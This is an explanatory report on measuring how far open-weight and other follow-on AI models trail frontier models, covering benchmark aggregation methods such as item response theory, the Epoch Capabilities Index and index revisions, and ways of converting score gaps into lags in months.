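# Measuring capability gaps between frontier and follow-on AI models

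## What does it mean for one AI model to be behind another?

A large language model is a program that reads text and produces text, computer code or commands to other software. Its abilities depend on its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that its developer sets by training the program on data. A few developers build the most capable models, known as the frontier, and some months later other models can do much of the same. Evaluators call the later models "behind" and often estimate by how much, but their estimates differ. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. In May the research group Epoch AI reported that the best downloadable models, a class that includes DeepSeek's, had trailed by four months on average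 since January. Such estimates differ partly because evaluators use different tests and calculations, and partly because they mean different things by "behind".

### Frontier models and follow-on models

A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given date. Developers usually have models in testing that the public cannot use, so where the frontier lies depends on whether those models count. CAISI uses the most capable publicly released models. Including unreleased models would put the frontier further ahead.

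A follow-on model is a model from any developer that can do some or all of what an earlier frontier model could do. Open-weight models get the most attention. Their developers publish the parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify them, whereas a closed model runs only on its developer's service or on licensed hosts. The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time.

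Closed models from rival laboratories can also be followers. Epoch AI uses a statistical method called item response theory to combine scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Meta's closed model Muse Spark, released in April 2026, scores 155.1 on it, almost exactly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Frontier developers also make their own followers, which are smaller and cheaper versions of their main models. OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano on the same day in August 2025, and Epoch AI scores them at 150.0, 145.6 and 141.0. GPT-5 mini scores below GPT-5 but above Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0), Anthropic's flagship from February 2025.

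Some follow-on models are distilled, meaning that their developers trained them on another model's outputs. A distilled model may be open-weight or closed. Frontier developers also release open-weight models, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b two days before it released GPT-5.

### What a test consists of

Evaluators compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Some benchmarks consist of questions, while others test agents. An agent is a model that works towards a goal in steps, running commands or using other tools and reading the results before choosing the next step. The software around the model, called a scaffold or harness, supplies the tools, memory, instructions and checks, so an agent's score depends on the scaffold as well as the model.

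Evaluators must also decide how long a model may keep trying. They usually set a token budget, which limits how many tokens (words or fragments of words) the model may read and write during one attempt. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked models' hacking abilities since 2023, uses very different budgets for different tests. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in mid-2026, AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It also ran models on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing multi-step attacks. The attack on this range has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and AISI limited each run to 100 million tokens. A small budget lowers the results of a model that would have kept making progress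 much more than those of a model that stalls early.

### Scores, months, money and reliability

People use "gap" for at least four quantities, and a model can be far behind on one but level or ahead on another.

A score gap is the difference between two models' scores on the same scale at the same date. It is easy to compute but hard to interpret, because how much a point matters depends on the scale. Epoch AI reports an average gap of 8 ECI points between open-weight and closed models, which means little to an outsider without its comparison to the similar gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. When the best models all score near a benchmark's maximum, the score gap can almost vanish even if one model is much stronger.

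A capability lag is the time between a frontier model reaching a level of capability and a follow-on model reaching it. Much of the measure's appeal is that months are a familiar unit. However, the same gap in points can correspond to different numbers of months. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 were released eight and a half months apart, but Epoch equates about the same difference in points with a four-month lag for open-weight models.

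An example shows how the rate can change. Suppose the frontier starts at 100 points and climbs by one point a month for two years, then by two points a month. A follow-on model family stays 10 points lower throughout.

| Month | Frontier score | Follow-on score | Score gap | When the frontier had the follow-on's score | Capability lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 112 | 102 | 10 | month 2 | 10 months |
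| 24 | 124 | 114 | 10 | month 14 | 10 months |
| 26 | 128 | 118 | 10 | month 18 | 8 months |
| 29 | 134 | 124 | 10 | month 24 | 5 months |
| 36 | 148 | 138 | 10 | month 31 | 5 months |

While the pace is steady, the lag in months equals the score gap divided by the frontier's monthly gain. With a gap of 10 points, the lag is ten months when the frontier gains 1 point a month and five months when it gains 2. The lag shrinks in the months just after the frontier speeds up, because the follow-on family is climbing at the new pace through levels that the frontier passed at the old one. Its developers have doubled their own pace, but this has only kept the score gap at 10 points. If they had stayed ten months behind, the gap would have grown to 20 points. During this period, a commentator could correctly describe the gap as "closing" in months or "not closing" in points.

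AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months for two 2026 models, in a period when it also saw rapid progress at the frontier. A faster frontier can shorten the lag with no change in the score gap, so the drop in months does not by itself establish that open-weight models have come closer in ability. The frontier also advances in jumps. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking ability that AISI had recorded, and AISI would not predict whether open-weight models would repeat them. Until one does, we know only that the lag at that level is at least the time elapsed so far.

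A model can be further behind on some measures than on others. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in mid-June 2026, was similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and similar in cybersecurity to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. GLM-5.2 was therefore about six months behind overall and about four months behind in cybersecurity.

A cost gap is the difference in what it costs to get the same result from two models, and the follow-on model is often cheaper. At advertised prices, AISI's 100-million-token run on the cyber range cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But the results were not equal, since DeepSeek V4 Pro got less far through the attack than Opus 4.5. The fairer comparison covers only the tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. On those, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12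 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a ratio of about 45 to one. AISI ran the open-weight models on other companies' hosting, so its actual bills may have differed, but hardly by enough to reverse that last ratio.

The reliability gap is the easiest to overlook, because models with the same average score can differ in reliability. Suppose two models each succeed in 60% of their attempts on a benchmark. The consistent model solves the same 60% of tasks every time and never solves the rest, while the inconsistent model has a 60% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Given five attempts per task, the consistent model solves 60% of the tasks at least once, and the inconsistent one solves about 99%. If a task counts as solved only when all five attempts succeed, the consistent model still scores 60%, but the inconsistent one falls to about 8%. An attacker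 who can keep retrying may need only one success, while a firm processing invoices needs all five. Evaluators therefore learn more from the spread of results than from the mean alone. For its cyber range, AISI plots the worst and best of ten runs around each model's average.

### Who measures, and for what

AISI measures the lag because it regards this period as time for defenders to prepare. Defenders with access to the most capable closed models can use them to strengthen their systems before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, bar users and withdraw the model. Once a model's weights are public, the developer permanently loses those options, and others can remove the remaining safeguards. For this purpose, the gap should be measured in months and should reflect the most that a determined user can get an open-weight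 model to do. AISI acknowledges that it made no special effort at elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do in a test, and that its results probably understate the open-weight models' abilities slightly. If so, defenders have a little less time than the published figure.

CAISI tracks the gap over time between the most capable publicly released American models and the most capable Chinese ones, so the followers can include closed Chinese models but not American open-weight ones. This comparison suits a government interested in its national lead, but it measures a different gap from AISI's, even when both include DeepSeek V4 Pro.

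According to *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI tracks how far open models lag behind the frontier, how quickly that lag is shrinking, and how long frontier capabilities take to reach ordinary users. The last measure goes beyond comparing open and closed models. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year or less, which matters to anyone who hopes to control access to a capability by controlling large data centres.

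Commercial index makers, such as Artificial Analysis, rank models for customers choosing between them, and list price and speed beside the scores. Developers publish results for their own models, as Z.ai did for GLM-5.2. They have an interest in looking close to the frontier, and they choose which benchmarks and competitors to show. Buyers may not need a frontier model. They need to know whether a cheaper one does their own work reliably enough, and some will accept a lower score for advantages that benchmarks don't measure, such as being able to run an open-weight model on their own machines, where the supplier cannot alter or retire it.

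### Relative capability in EU law

In the European Union, a model's distance from other models also has legal consequences. The EU's AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Developers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code, which the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes as adequate for the purpose. The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) allows a developer to treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a given risk. The reference model must have been on the market before the chapter appeared, or have passed a full risk assessment that the developer reported to the EU's AI Office. The developer must also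 know the reference model well. The code presumes this for the developer's own models, but a rival's closed model would rarely meet the condition. The new model must then raise no materially different risk scenario, score no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks (within a negligible margin of error), and have no known difference that would materially increase the risk. A developer that documents all this need not use independent external evaluators for that risk. If the finding holds for every risk it has identified, the developer also need not update its report to the AI Office every six months.

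Under this test, a benchmark that overstates the new model's abilities makes the exemption harder to get, while one that fails to draw them out makes it easier. The code calls for thorough elicitation and a wide safety margin. The AI Office has been able to enforce the underlying duties since 2 August 2026, and according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August.

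Another clause in the code by Samwald and colleagues exempts a model from the duties to protect it against theft if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. Read literally, the clause means that the capability lag of open-weight models determines how long a developer that follows the code must guard its weights. The clause does not specify a benchmark or margin for deciding when a model has become inferior.

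## How are results from many benchmarks put on one scale?

To decide whether one model is inferior to another, an evaluator needs results from more than one test, but many of those results are missing. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate after one to three years, meaning that the best models all score near the maximum. Evaluators then write harder tests, and few run old models on the new tests or new models on the old ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks, but has results for only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible combinations of model and benchmark.

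Even where the table is complete, many entries carry little information. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes these scores, in per cent:

| Model | OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | SMT 2025 (mathematics) | PortBench (software) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 78.0 |
| Mythos Preview | 99.5 | 95.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 98.6 | 97.8 | 41.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | 97.1 | 95.7 | 60.7 |
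| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.1 | 95.7 | 43.8 |

Both mathematics tests use public competition problems for advanced high school students. In PortBench, which is private, a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, and its score is the share of hidden test cases that the new version passes. On OTIS-AIME, the five models are within three points of each other. On SMT, Mythos Preview comes last, but its standard error is 3.5 points, so the order means very little. On PortBench, the same models score from 42% to 80%.

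Averaging scores across benchmarks can understate the gap between two models. GLM-5.2 trails Mythos Preview by 38 points on PortBench, but by only 20 on the average of PortBench and OTIS-AIME, because OTIS-AIME is saturated and both models score almost the same on it. A test that is far too hard also shrinks the average gap, since every model scores close to zero.

### CAISI's one-parameter model

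CAISI combines its results with item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams. Models take the place of students, and benchmark tasks take the place of questions. CAISI uses the simplest version, in which each model has one ability, θ, and each task has one difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. One more unit of ability raises the probability of success to 73%, and two more units raise it to 88%.

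CAISI estimates both the abilities and the difficulties by finding the values that best fit the table of successes and failures. The table can be incomplete. In its May evaluation, CAISI had no result for GPT-5.4 mini on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, but still placed the model at 749 points based on its other results. This works only if GPT-5.4 mini is about as good at abstract reasoning as its other scores suggest.

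The points are on a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess. An increase of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so a 90% chance of success is odds of 9. In the one-parameter model, the odds equal e^(θ − δ), where θ is the AI model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. The ratio of two AI models' odds on the same task depends only on the difference in their abilities, because the task's difficulty cancels out.

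In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI gave the model a score of 800 and GPT-5.5 a score of 1260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)).

| DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance of solving a task | Its odds | GPT-5.5's odds | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.14 | 12% |
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.6 | 61% |
| 50% | 1 | 14 | 93% |
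| 90% | 9 | 127 | 99% |

The same difference in ability produces a gap of 51 percentage points on a task that the weaker model solves one time in ten, but 9 percentage points on a task that it nearly always solves. The scale accounts for this saturation, so a small difference in scores near the ceiling can reflect a large difference in ability. CAISI's 95% confidence interval for each model is plus or minus 28 points on the scale. If the two errors are independent, the true ratio of the models' odds of solving a task is probably between 11 and 18.

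The factor of 14 applies to single tasks, not to a benchmark's total score. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.5 scored 79% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46%, an odds ratio of only about 4. This is partly because most benchmarks include some tasks that both models solve and some that neither can. Suppose the weaker model always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third, and solves the rest half the time. It scores 50%, and a model 460 points stronger scores about 64%.

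IRT still requires choosing weights. If two models take the same tasks, the one-parameter model ranks them in the same order as a weighted average would. CAISI gave equal weight to each of five domains, and to each benchmark within a domain. Mathematics therefore counted as much as abstract reasoning, although all four models in CAISI's published table scored at least 90% on every mathematics test, while the lowest score on ARC-AGI-2, the abstract reasoning test, was 46%. CAISI's July list has no abstract reasoning test and adds a second current test of hacking, so the May and July scores measure slightly different things.

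### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

CAISI runs its own tests and has the result of every task. Epoch AI wants to compare models over many years, and for many older benchmarks only the overall scores exist. Ho and colleagues therefore treat a whole benchmark as the unit, and predict a model's score on it as

score = σ(α(C − D)).

C is the model's capability, and D is the benchmark's difficulty, defined as the capability at which a model would score 50%. The slope, α, depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small increase in capability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them, so the curve is steep. Epoch AI expects steep benchmarks to saturate quickly, while shallow ones can separate models over a wider range.

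Because slopes differ between benchmarks, the same ECI gap can correspond to different changes in the odds of a correct answer. For example, when one model scores 50% on a benchmark, a model 8 ECI points more capable scores 69% if the slope is 0.1 per point and 92% if it is 0.3.

Models that have taken several benchmarks link those benchmarks. Suppose model A scored 95% on an old test and 20% on a new one, model B took only the old test and scored 60%, and model C took only the new test and scored 70%. A's results show that the new test is much harder, so C can be ranked above B even though they share no test. One model's results would be weak evidence, so the method relies on many overlaps, and Ho and colleagues left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimised the squared differences between predicted and actual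 scores, with a small penalty on extreme values.

Only relative positions on this scale have meaning, because adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty wouldn't change any predictions. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning about language, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and the original GPT-4 scores 1.60. Epoch AI's published index uses larger numbers and lists the same two models at 150.0 and 126.0. The index now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI.

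Because the method works on whole benchmarks, the weight it gives a task depends on how tasks are grouped. If someone split one benchmark into two similar halves, its tasks would get about twice the weight, although the tasks themselves had not changed. (IRT proper works on individual questions, so the ECI is a close relative of it.) Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard the newest benchmarks are, because few models do well on them at first and most of the data lie on the flat bottom of the curve. Epoch AI runs some tests itself under consistent conditions and takes other results from outside sources, where the scaffold may differ from model to model. When a model had results at several settings, Ho and colleagues kept the best one. In the published data, GPT-5.5 has one ECI score rather than separate scores for low and very high reasoning effort.

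Epoch AI computes an interval for each ECI score by bootstrapping. It repeatedly draws a new dataset at random from the existing one, so that some results appear more than once and others drop out, and refits the whole scale each time. The spread of a model's refitted scores shows how much its position depends on particular results. These intervals are wide and extend further above the score than below it. GPT-5.5 scores 158.2, with an interval from 155.4 to 165.8. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scores 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. The error bars in the paper by Ho and colleagues come from a different procedure, in which they moved one model's capability until the fit became 5% worse.

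Both intervals extend about 3 points down and almost 8 points up. The most likely explanation is that only a few hard benchmarks determine the top of the scale, so the scores of all the strong models rise together when a redrawn dataset omits some of those benchmarks. This shared rise leaves the gap between the models mostly unchanged, so the overlap between the two intervals doesn't imply that the models might be equal. To estimate the error on the gap, an analyst would have to recompute the gap in every redrawn dataset.

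The same formula gives different numbers when fitted to different data. According to hugobowne, in *Epoch AI*, Anthropic uses its own version of the ECI with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few results link these benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's.

### Weighted averages and their revisions

The company Artificial Analysis uses a simpler method for its Intelligence Index, which is a weighted average of test scores. Artificial Analysis says the current version has nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Most of the tests produce a percentage, but AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating from comparisons between models' work. Artificial Analysis converts this rating by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so a rating of 1,500 counts as 50%.

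Anyone can check such an average, but it includes no estimate of how hard the tests are. When a harder test replaces an easier one, every score on the index can fall even if the models haven't changed. For example, a model that scores 90% on a test with a tenth of the weight and 25% on its replacement loses 6.5 points. VentureBeat reported that when Artificial Analysis replaced several saturated tests in January 2026, the top score fell from 73 to about 50.

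The open-weight model Kimi K3, also from Moonshot AI, is a confusing case. On 7 September 2026, Goodtech's *L'IA ouverte talonne les géants propriétaires* (2026) gave it 59.7 points, six behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and presented this as a historic narrowing of the gap. The next day, Artificial Analysis listed Kimi K3 at 44 and Fable 5.1 at 53, a gap of nine points.

Goodtech attributed its figures to version 4.2 of the index, but they almost certainly come from version 4.1.1, which was in use until early September. The lower figures come from version 4.3, which replaced tests with only 15% of the total weight. That revision could have lowered a model's score by at most 15 points, and Kimi K3 lost more. Goodtech's figures also fit the scores from when version 4.1.1 was in use. In August, Willison (2026) reported a score equivalent to 53 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Goodtech has it at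 53.2. Kimi K3 scored 57 in July, before a change of grading models in August, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026).

The drop from about 60 to 44 spans two revisions in one week. In the first, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, a saturated science test, and added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf. GDP.pdf consists of questions about long professional documents, and an answer gets credit only if it meets every criterion. The best model scored 33%. The second revision added a harder set of command-line tasks and a test of office automation.

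Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a larger revision, version 5, on 27 October. Two days later, 송 (2026) still reported scores from the previous version on the Korean news site Wikitree. In those scores, Moonshot AI's newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The version 5 score for GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, comes from *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026).

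| Index version | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 (August) | 59.5 | 59.7 | – | 65.7 | – |
| 4.3 (early September) | 44 | 44 | – | 53 | 53 |
| 4.3.2 (October) | – | – | 55 | – | 53 |
| 5.0 (27 October) | 32 | – | 46 | – | 57 |

GLM-5.3's score fell from almost 60 points to 32 between August and the end of October. Harder tests cannot fully explain the drop, because between versions 4.3 and 5, GPT-6 Astra gained 4 points while GLM-5.3 lost 12. Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 2 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra to 11 points behind. By Artificial Analysis's own count, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12.

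Version 5 raised the share of the index based on private tasks or answers from 45% to 60%. It also dropped three older tests and added two new ones. One is a coding test that requires changes good enough for a project's maintainers to accept, and the other tests scientific work at the command line. Because these changes were made together, the totals cannot show which one hurt the open-weight models.

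A chart that joins scores from different versions therefore cannot be used to track progress. Raschka (2026), who lists the index beside technical descriptions of 110 models, keeps each version's scores in a separate field. Only 15 of those models had a version 5 total on 2 November, so each revision also leaves new gaps in the table. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5 to track capability over time on one continuous scale.

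### Separate scales for separate eras

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis reject a continuous scale, arguing that every benchmark belongs to a period because people design it to separate the models of the day. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic) and choose a different set of benchmarks for each. These range from school mathematics problems and short programming exercises in the early set to web research and long software tasks in the agentic set.

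One method is to set the best result on each benchmark within an era to 100, express the other results relative to it, and take a plain average for each model. In the first era, GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 75.7 and Meta's open-weight Llama 2 scores 39.9. Scoring each era separately keeps saturated tests out of later comparisons, and the method needs no statistical model. But dividing by the best result makes gaps on hard tests look larger. If the best model scores 20% and another scores 10%, the second gets 50 points. If they score 90% and 80%, the second gets 89. A new leader also lowers every other model's score.

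Points from different eras are not comparable either. Cloutier and colleagues compare a gap of 12.1 points at the start of the reasoning era with one of 35.8 at the start of the previous era, but the two figures come from different tests, and their method does not link them. Their main comparison is in months, which avoids this problem but still depends on which model they count as the start of an era. They chose Claude Opus 4.5 for the agentic era because it was reliable in use, though they note that GPT-5.2 did better on their benchmarks. They chose those benchmarks partly by "personal taste and popularity".

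### Is capability one quantity?

All these methods give each AI model a single number, which suggests that models differ mainly in one underlying capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't strictly true, and they tested how well it works as an approximation by comparing the scores predicted by their statistical model with the actual scores. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, the average R² was 0.81, which means that one number per AI model accounted for about four fifths of the variation in scores. For benchmarks with more than 25 results, the average was 0.71.

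They also tested the scale against an external measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Capability on their scale tracked the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85. The median R² was 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks where they could make the same comparison. Combining benchmarks evidently captures something that most individual benchmarks do not.

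The errors follow a pattern, however. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repair, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the companies train for different strengths. They also cite Burnham's analysis of mostly the same data, in which two factors explained most of the variation. These were general capability and a profile of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, which Burnham named "Claudiness".

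A single score can fit the whole dataset well and still be a poor guide to the gap between two current models. GPT-5 is better than GPT-4 at almost everything, and pairs like that make the overall fit look good. Models released a few months apart differ much less in general capability, so their relative strengths on different tasks matter more. Five closed models released between February and April 2026 have ECI scores between 155.1 and 156.2. The index is almost no help in choosing among them, and their results on particular kinds of work are much more useful.

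Two models can have different strengths even within one field. CAISI's July report includes two current tests of hacking. On ExploitBench, where models turn known flaws in a web browser's code into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57% and GPT-5.5 scored 41%. On CTF-Archive, a set of 285 security puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and Mythos Preview scored 66%. The difference on CTF-Archive is small enough to be due to chance. But Mythos Preview's large lead on ExploitBench did not carry over to CTF-Archive, as it should have if hacking were a single ability.

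An average hides how a model's scores vary across categories. Raschka breaks the index score of the open-weight model Mistral Large 4 into its four categories. Its total is 26.0, but it scores 40.6 in knowledge work and 13.0 in science. A model that scored 26 in every category would have the same total but suit different users. If a follow-on model's strengths and weaknesses differ from the frontier's, the measured gap depends on how much weight each category gets.

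Evaluators can fit a separate scale for each field. CAISI does this for hacking, which let it place GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than overall. Epoch AI publishes separate versions of the ECI for software engineering and mathematics. A narrower scale uses fewer benchmarks. CAISI's hacking scale uses four, compared with 15 for its overall scale, and CAISI has no result for DeepSeek V4 Pro on one of the four, ExploitBench.

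## How is a difference in scores turned into a lag in months?

To express a gap in scores as a lag in months, an evaluator has to find when the frontier reached the follow-on model's score. The frontier advances one release at a time, so a follow-on model seldom matches an older model's score exactly. The evaluator has to decide which older model to count as its equal and which date to measure the lag from. Evaluators make these decisions differently, and their choices can change the result by several months even when the scores are the same.

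### Counting back from a single score

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses the simplest rule. He counts back from the day an open-weight model's parameters became public to the first day any publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score. His scores come from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which keeps one scale over time. By this count, DeepSeek-R1, released on 20 January 2025, was 130 days behind OpenAI's o1-preview, which came out on 12 September 2024 and was the company's first model trained to reason at length before answering.

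Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot AI published its weights on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind on 3 December, although the model had not changed. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, then drops suddenly. An evaluator who measures on the day of a strong open-weight release therefore gets the lowest figure that the rule will give for some time. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by between four and 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven.

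Raschka's figures also show that points convert unevenly into days. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 31-point deficit equalled a lag of 93 days, while Ergo's further 14 points added another 84 days. This happened because the frontier took almost three months to climb from Ergo's level to Kimi K3.1 Pro's, then climbed about twice as far in roughly the same time.

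The lag also depends on which release date is used. Artificial Analysis had scored Kimi K3.1 Pro by 29 October, before the weights were public, so for a customer willing to use a hosted service the lag was probably 58 days or fewer. Raschka notes that the closed laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, which would lengthen every lag.

### When are two models level?

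Raschka takes each score at face value, but scores contain error, and a tiny difference between them can change the lag by months. On the ECI, Epoch AI gives GPT-5 a score of 150.00 and GLM-5.1, an open-weight model that Z.ai released on 7 April 2026, a score of 149.94. At face value, GLM-5.1 had not caught up with GPT-5, so its lag starts at GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025 and comes to eight months. But no evaluator could tell those two scores apart. If the models count as equal, the lag starts only when a better model overtook GPT-5. Assuming that GPT-5 led until Google released Gemini 3 Pro (153.5) on 18 November 2025, the lag is about four and a half months, more than three months shorter.

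Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate counts a statistical tie as catching up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score to date and looked for the most recent day on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. It compared the two models' scores in each bootstrap dataset and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. The lag averaged four months across all the days, or six months when Epoch AI required the open-weight model's own ECI score to be higher.

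The 5% rule favors the follower, since a closed model can come out ahead in 94% of the redrawn datasets and still count as matched. The rule treats models as level until the data show otherwise, so noisier data produce a shorter lag, and an index too imprecise to separate any two models would give a lag of zero. If the open-weight model instead had to win in 95% of the datasets, the lag would be at least six months and probably more. Both standards are reasonable for different purposes. A security planner who fears being caught unprepared has reason to prefer the 5% rule, while a buyer who wants assurance that the cheaper model is as good would want a much stricter one.

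Epoch AI applied the allowance for ties only to the lag in months and calculated the gap of 8 ECI points directly from the models' scores. This helps explain why a gap of 8 points corresponds to a lag of four months here, when OpenAI took more than twice as long to advance a similar distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The 8-point gap is better paired with the six-month figure.

### Starting from score levels

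An evaluator can also start from a series of score thresholds on a benchmark, say every five percentage points, rather than from particular models. The lag at each threshold is the time from when the first closed model crosses it to when the first open-weight model does. A strong open-weight release may be the first to cross several thresholds at once. If the same closed model was also the first across more than one of them, it makes sense to count that pair of models only once, because otherwise a single large jump would dominate the average.

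Crossing times require no statistical model of capability, but they require a benchmark with results for nearly every important model. If the first closed model that would have crossed the threshold was never tested, the lag is measured from a later date and comes out too short, while a missing open-weight model can delay the end date and make the lag too long. When results are incomplete, the evaluator has to judge case by case whether the first model recorded as crossing was plausibly the true first.

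The first model to cross a threshold is often one that had a lucky run, a bias known as the winner's curse. Suppose that ten closed models and two open-weight models all have a true score of 48%, and that any one result has a standard error of 2 points. The probability that at least one model reaches a 50% threshold is about 82% for the closed group and 29% for the open-weight group. The lag would probably start being counted from a closed model's result even though no closed model was any better. Because evaluators usually test more closed models than open-weight ones, this bias tends to lengthen the measured lag. Testing similar numbers of both, or repeating the runs to shrink the error, would reduce the bias.

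In October 2025, Epoch AI applied a version of the method to the ECI and found an average lag of 3.5 months between the two groups across all the score levels both had reached, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Ties again counted as catching up, so DeepSeek-V2, at 125 points, was treated as level with GPT-4, at 126, about 14 months after GPT-4 came out. At times the gap closed entirely. Epoch AI rated Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time, until OpenAI released o1-mini. Raschka, using a different index and making no allowance for ties, puts the same Llama model 71 days behind at its release.

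In May 2026 Epoch AI described its four-month lag as slightly larger than the earlier figure, which it rounded to three. But the two figures are calculated slightly differently, one as an average over points and the other as an average over days. Suppose the lag is ten months for two years, while open-weight models gain 24 points, and then five months for one year, while they gain another 24. The average lag is 7.5 months over points but 8.3 months over days, because the ten-month lag lasted twice as long. Since the methods differ in this way and the October estimate has such a wide interval, the rise from 3.5 months to four is not evidence that the gap has widened.

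### Matched pairs and trend lines

AISI pairs each open-weight model with an older closed model that performs comparably on the same tests, then counts the months between their release dates. This method produced its figure of 4 to 7 months in cybersecurity. Readers can see which models AISI paired and object to a particular pair. But AISI does not say how close two scores must be to count as comparable, and it can choose pairs only from the models it has tested.

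The partner must also have been at the frontier when it came out. On AISI's cyber range, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not led the field in hacking even at release. The comparison therefore shows that DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag on the cyber range was at least seven months, but it doesn't give an upper limit. AISI leaves this case out of its headline range of lag estimates.

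CAISI also matches models, as when it placed GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, but its charts use trend lines. For each country, it keeps only the models that scored higher on its IRT scale than any earlier model from that country. It starts with OpenAI's o1, because frontier models from then on could reason at length. It then fits a straight line to each country's remaining models by least squares, which minimizes the total squared distance between the line and the points. The lag is the horizontal distance between the American and Chinese lines.

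A fitted line uses every record-holder, so one lucky or unlucky result matters less than it does in a matched pair. The estimated lag also doesn't form a sawtooth, because the line continues between releases. But CAISI has to assume that each country progresses steadily on its scale. It draws a 95% confidence band around each line, built so that any straight line that leaves the band at any point is statistically inconsistent with the data. The band shows how uncertain the line is only if progress is linear, which it sometimes isn't. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on the ECI, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Refitting a line after such a jump also changes the estimated lag for past dates.

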